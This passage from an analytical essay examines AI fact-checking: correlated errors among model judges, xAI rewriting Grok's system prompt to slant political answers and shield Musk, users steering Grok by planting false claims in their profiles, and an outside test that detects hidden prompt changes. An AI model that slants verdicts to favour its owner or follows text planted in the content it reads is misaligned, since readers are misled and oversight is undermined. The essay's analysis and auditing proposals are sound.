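Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The table applies the formula to checkers that are each wrong 5% of the time. The last column also assumes that in a share ρ of cases the three checkers are all right or all wrong for a common reason, and that they err independently in the rest.

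| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Two checkers both wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The two middle rows use measured correlations. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 in the text answers of 15 open models that judged the same statements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence related to another. At these levels, a vote among three equally good checkers would still have less than half the error rate of a single checker, but it would be wrong about two and a half to three times as often as a vote among three independent checkers.

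Actual panels have done worse than this. Kohli calculates that the nine models are worth 2.2 independent votes, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k models. The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main test, while its best member alone was right 71.8%. On two other tests, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Human annotators also share errors, but they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same measure, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

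*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Better models may not fix this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on large sets of exam questions. In one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, buying from different developers lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but pairs from different families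 still accepted 8.9% of false claims together, only slightly less than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the models' judgments, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, since *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases in which models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. The amount of overlap also depends on the subject. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models failed the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, while at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 science questions correctly.

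These studies mostly used exam questions and logic puzzles, so they provide little direct evidence about news. Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so chatbots that search the web are not interchangeable. But in a data void they retrieve the same few pages. Google's and Microsoft's systems both repeated the false accusation against James Talarico on the same morning, so a vote between them would have counted it as true.

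Models also have similar political views, which could affect the sources and context they choose. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), leading models answered a Swiss political questionnaire more alike (92.3% agreement) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%). *PoliticsBench* (2026) places seven of eight models moderately to the left and Grok slightly, but not significantly, to the right. Grok also stood out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which compares six models on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. Its positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, compared with 0.82 for Claude and Gemini. This difference does not necessarily make Grok balanced. When asked to vote on 48 past referendums in the Swiss study, it voted yes on only three.

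### What Grok's owner has changed

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner changing a model's answers. Elon Musk's company xAI has repeatedly rewritten Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users discovered that the prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee.

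On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m., somebody at xAI changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. The person who made it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing its prompts. If xAI's explanations are right, both the owner and any employee who can edit the prompt can change a model's verdicts.

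The changes that summer were company policy. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. The May version declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Grok replied to a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". xAI then instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and, according to Fortune (2025), to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The July version answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

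Musk also disliked Grok's answer that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". He promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right. A version sold to businesses without the new instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant. But the owner's control was crude. FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left. xAI also had to apologise for other effects of the instructions, including posts in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

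In the same month, the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). xAI responded by instructing Grok to give its own reasoned view when asked about its preferences. Willison (2025) reproduces the instruction.

Grok has remained erratic. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) recalls a phase when Grok praised Musk as more brilliant than Isaac Newton, and reports that in August 2026 users got it to repeat false accusations against him by planting them in their profiles. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok publicly criticised Musk over the company he kept on X. An owner can't dictate everything such a model writes, but an answer that embarrasses the owner is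 weak evidence of the model's independence if users can produce one by planting a sentence in their profiles.

The newspaper tested political questions, not fact-checks of posts. Over roughly the same months, Renault and colleagues found that Grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so the new prompts did not make its fact-checks favor Republicans. But that average could easily hide the effect of a narrow instruction like the February change, which affected only answers about who spreads misinformation. Protecting a single person in this way may damage a fact-checking service more than a general slant would.

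### Pressure from governments

Governments can also influence a model's verdicts through its developer. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The truth-seeking requirement includes acknowledging uncertainty. The neutrality requirement lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" a model must not favour. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts and other documentation.

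The order covers only what the government buys, and most developers would endorse its general principles. But the buyer decides what counts as neutral, and a company that builds one model for all its customers has a reason to satisfy the largest one. Also in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The demand put direct pressure on the companies over a particular judgment, though the question has no factual answer.

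Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that could undermine state power or national unity. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. These rules may be why Chinese chatbots often declined to respond when NewsGuard asked about pro-China falsehoods, although the test did not establish the cause.

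Developers will therefore probably find it easier to correct foreign governments than their own. When the US military spread the rumour about pork gelatin in a Chinese vaccine, accurate counterspeech would have meant contradicting the Pentagon, and a company that wanted defence contracts would have had a strong reason to stay quiet.

### Noticing a change and contesting a verdict

Most users could not tell that a company had changed its model's instructions, because a chatbot's answers vary anyway. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that outsiders can run without access to the model's internals. They asked a model the same open-ended questions several times on two occasions, and a program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how similar the average answers from the two occasions were. To see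 whether the difference could be chance, they repeatedly shuffled the answers between the occasions and recalculated the similarity.

The test was run on models with and without a slanted prompt. Some slanted prompts instructed the model to let belief in a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning that belief. The test gave the right result in 95% to 100% of cases, including all 50 trials with Grok 4. Those trials compared Grok 4's published prompt either with itself or with a slanted version.

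The method detects changes in a model's answers, whether or not they introduce bias. Even a typing error in the prompt can set it off, and it would miss a slant that was present from the model's first day. The Grok trials also tested only one altered prompt, which used a conservative Christian worldview. That is much broader than an instruction to protect one politician. With the researchers' threshold, a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Auditors would have to read the answers to find out what an alarm meant.

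Arguing with a model is a weak way to appeal its judgement. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, confronted 14 models with objections such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, often while apologising. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim least often (0.8%), and a small DeepSeek model did so most often (40%).

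Neither figure is good or bad in itself, since some of the original answers were right and the objections contained no new evidence. But differences that large between models suggest that whether a challenge succeeds depends heavily on which model the user is arguing with. Even if a model backs down, everyone else who asks may still get the first answer. A person whose post a bot has wrongly corrected needs someone who can withdraw the correction and tell the people who saw it that it was wrong.

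### One owner and many raters on X

X is the closest real-world test of the centralization argument. One company runs the platform, develops Grok and operates the Community Writer, which wrote just over half of the notes displayed in June 2026. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, through the bridging algorithm.

This limits what the owner can do. If Musk wanted a misleading note under a political opponent's post, raters on the opponent's side could block it, but they cannot block a reply from Grok. Outsiders can also propose notes on posts that the Community Writer ignores.

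Raters can do much less about notes that are never written. An instruction to the program to avoid posts by certain people would produce no bad notes for raters to reject. Researchers could look for such gaps by comparing the posts users question with the posts the program writes about, provided X kept publishing the data.

The company also sets the rules for the volunteers' votes, including the threshold for displaying a note. It decides how many notes each AI account may submit and how widely the feed spreads a post. It has published xAI's prompts for Grok and the code of X's feed, so outsiders might notice a crude change. Because the company has this control, the volunteers' veto protects readers better against one-sided notes than against the selective omission of notes.

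### What the centralization argument leaves out

Judgments about truth were concentrated before chatbots existed. Google has dominated web search for two decades and could push a page far down its results without most users noticing, and a small number of fact-checking organisations used to supply Meta's verdicts for the whole United States. A model that replaced them would take over from a system in which pluralism was already limited.

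The form of the answer has changed, however. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a search engine returns documents and leaves users to judge them, whereas a chatbot searches, selects and explains in one fluent reply. They call the resulting feeling of knowing something without having evaluated it "Epistemia". They also argue that language models only continue patterns in text and don't track truth. That is hard to reconcile with how often current models judge claims correctly, but their point about users doesn't depend on it. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback followed an AI that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right.

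A shared source can also improve public knowledge. Models have moved people towards the views of economists and away from conspiracy theories, and if most people would otherwise believe a rumour, it helps that several models give the same evidence against it. Such agreement is dangerous when the experts are wrong or have overlooked something. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that training on internet data builds the majority's way of knowing into the models, and that later adjustments change a model's output but not what it has learned. This is a legal argument without measurements, but the poor answers about Taiwan's local news fit it. On that subject, a state rather than a majority dominated the training text.

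Silence also influences what people believe. A developer that tells its model not to discuss elections leaves voters to rely on whatever other sources they find, and in the experiments by He and colleagues, some people treated "unverifiable" as a reason to distrust a true story. A company that already answers millions of questions can't avoid this influence by declining some of them, but it can choose not to send verdicts to people who didn't ask.

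### When a model deserves to be believed

Philosophers distinguish having the power to make people accept a claim from having earned their trust. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, summarise two accounts that apply well to fact-checking. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate only if following it helps people act better on reasons they already have. Linda Zagzebski holds that deferring to an authority is rational only when its judgement survives one's own reflection. Bye and Kuhlmann conclude that an authority that wants to override people's own accounts must show its grounds and stay open to correction, and that market position does not exempt it from doing so.

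By Raz's standard, a model could deserve trust about vaccine safety, because it knows the research better than most readers and they already want to avoid disease. It would not deserve the same trust to choose a Nigerian presidential candidate, because voters want different things from a president. Zagzebski's standard is harder to meet, because a bare verdict of "false" gives readers nothing to reflect on, even if it is accurate.

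Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose that a trustworthy system should show competence, make claims that others can test and refute, and behave in intellectually honest ways. They set aside whether a model understands anything, since a source can be reliable without understanding. They also want technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think without AI. A developer can demonstrate a model's competence with accuracy tests, but whether others can refute the model's claims depends on how much the developer discloses.

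OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to help users seek the truth without pursuing an agenda, and to take an objective point of view. They should present the main positions fairly on contested questions, but should not give unsupported claims equal weight on factual ones. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 similarly asks for balance on contested political questions and plain statements where the evidence is clear. It also asks Claude to help people reason for themselves, noting that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

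Both documents are better suited to a chatbot that answers questions than to a bot that seeks out strangers to change their minds. They also leave the model to make the difficult judgement of which questions are contested. For example, whether data centres raise household electricity bills is partly factual and partly disputed, and OpenAI has a financial stake in the answer. The companies wrote these principles and can revise them, so outsiders can use them to decide what to test for, but they don't oblige anyone to act on the results.

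### Remedies

Using models from several vendors protects better against a change by one owner than against mistakes the models share. It is probably best used to find doubtful cases rather than to settle them by vote. In the example with two checkers that are each wrong 5% of the time, disagreement would expose 71% of one checker's errors if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.25, and 58% if it were 0.39. People would then have to examine the disputed claims. Letting users choose the vendor works less well, because most partisans pick a fact-checker from their own side.

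Requiring approval from people who usually disagree guards against one-sided corrections, but it slows publication and keeps many accurate notes from appearing. It cannot prevent mistakes that both sides find plausible.

Published prompts would have exposed the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump at once, but only if the published text matched the text in use. After Grok's antisemitic posts that July, xAI blamed a prompt containing a line that Willison could not find in the published prompt history. He recommended that the public copy update automatically. Publishing prompts is still uncommon. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no disclosure for Google's and Meta's leading models. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major developer to publish the prompts of its chat products, although xAI's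 public collection still exists. Publishing prompts also does not expose slant that comes from training.

Outside audits can fill part of that gap by testing behaviour directly. An auditor could combine the test for sudden changes with a fixed set of true and false claims about all parties, including claims about the developer, its owner and its government. Public replies make this much easier, because anyone can collect them. A developer that ran a correction service could publish every verdict with its time and model version.

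Appeals work only if the system makes few enough mistakes for people to review them. The hypothetical checker that wrongly flagged 49,000 posts out of a million would overwhelm an appeals office. A service that corrected only posts repeating claims that fact-checkers had already refuted would produce far fewer disputes, and one decision about a claim could settle many of them. The person who decides appeals should not work for the team that runs the bot.

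Showing evidence instead of a verdict has the most experimental support. Specific facts accounted for most of the persuasion in the conspiracy experiments, and readers can check them directly, unlike a label. Evidence can still mislead when a model selects it to favour one side, and few people follow links. An answer that gives the strongest points for and against a claim, with their sources, would at least show readers the basis for the model's judgement. It would also make a slanted instruction harder to hide, because readers could see that one side was missing.
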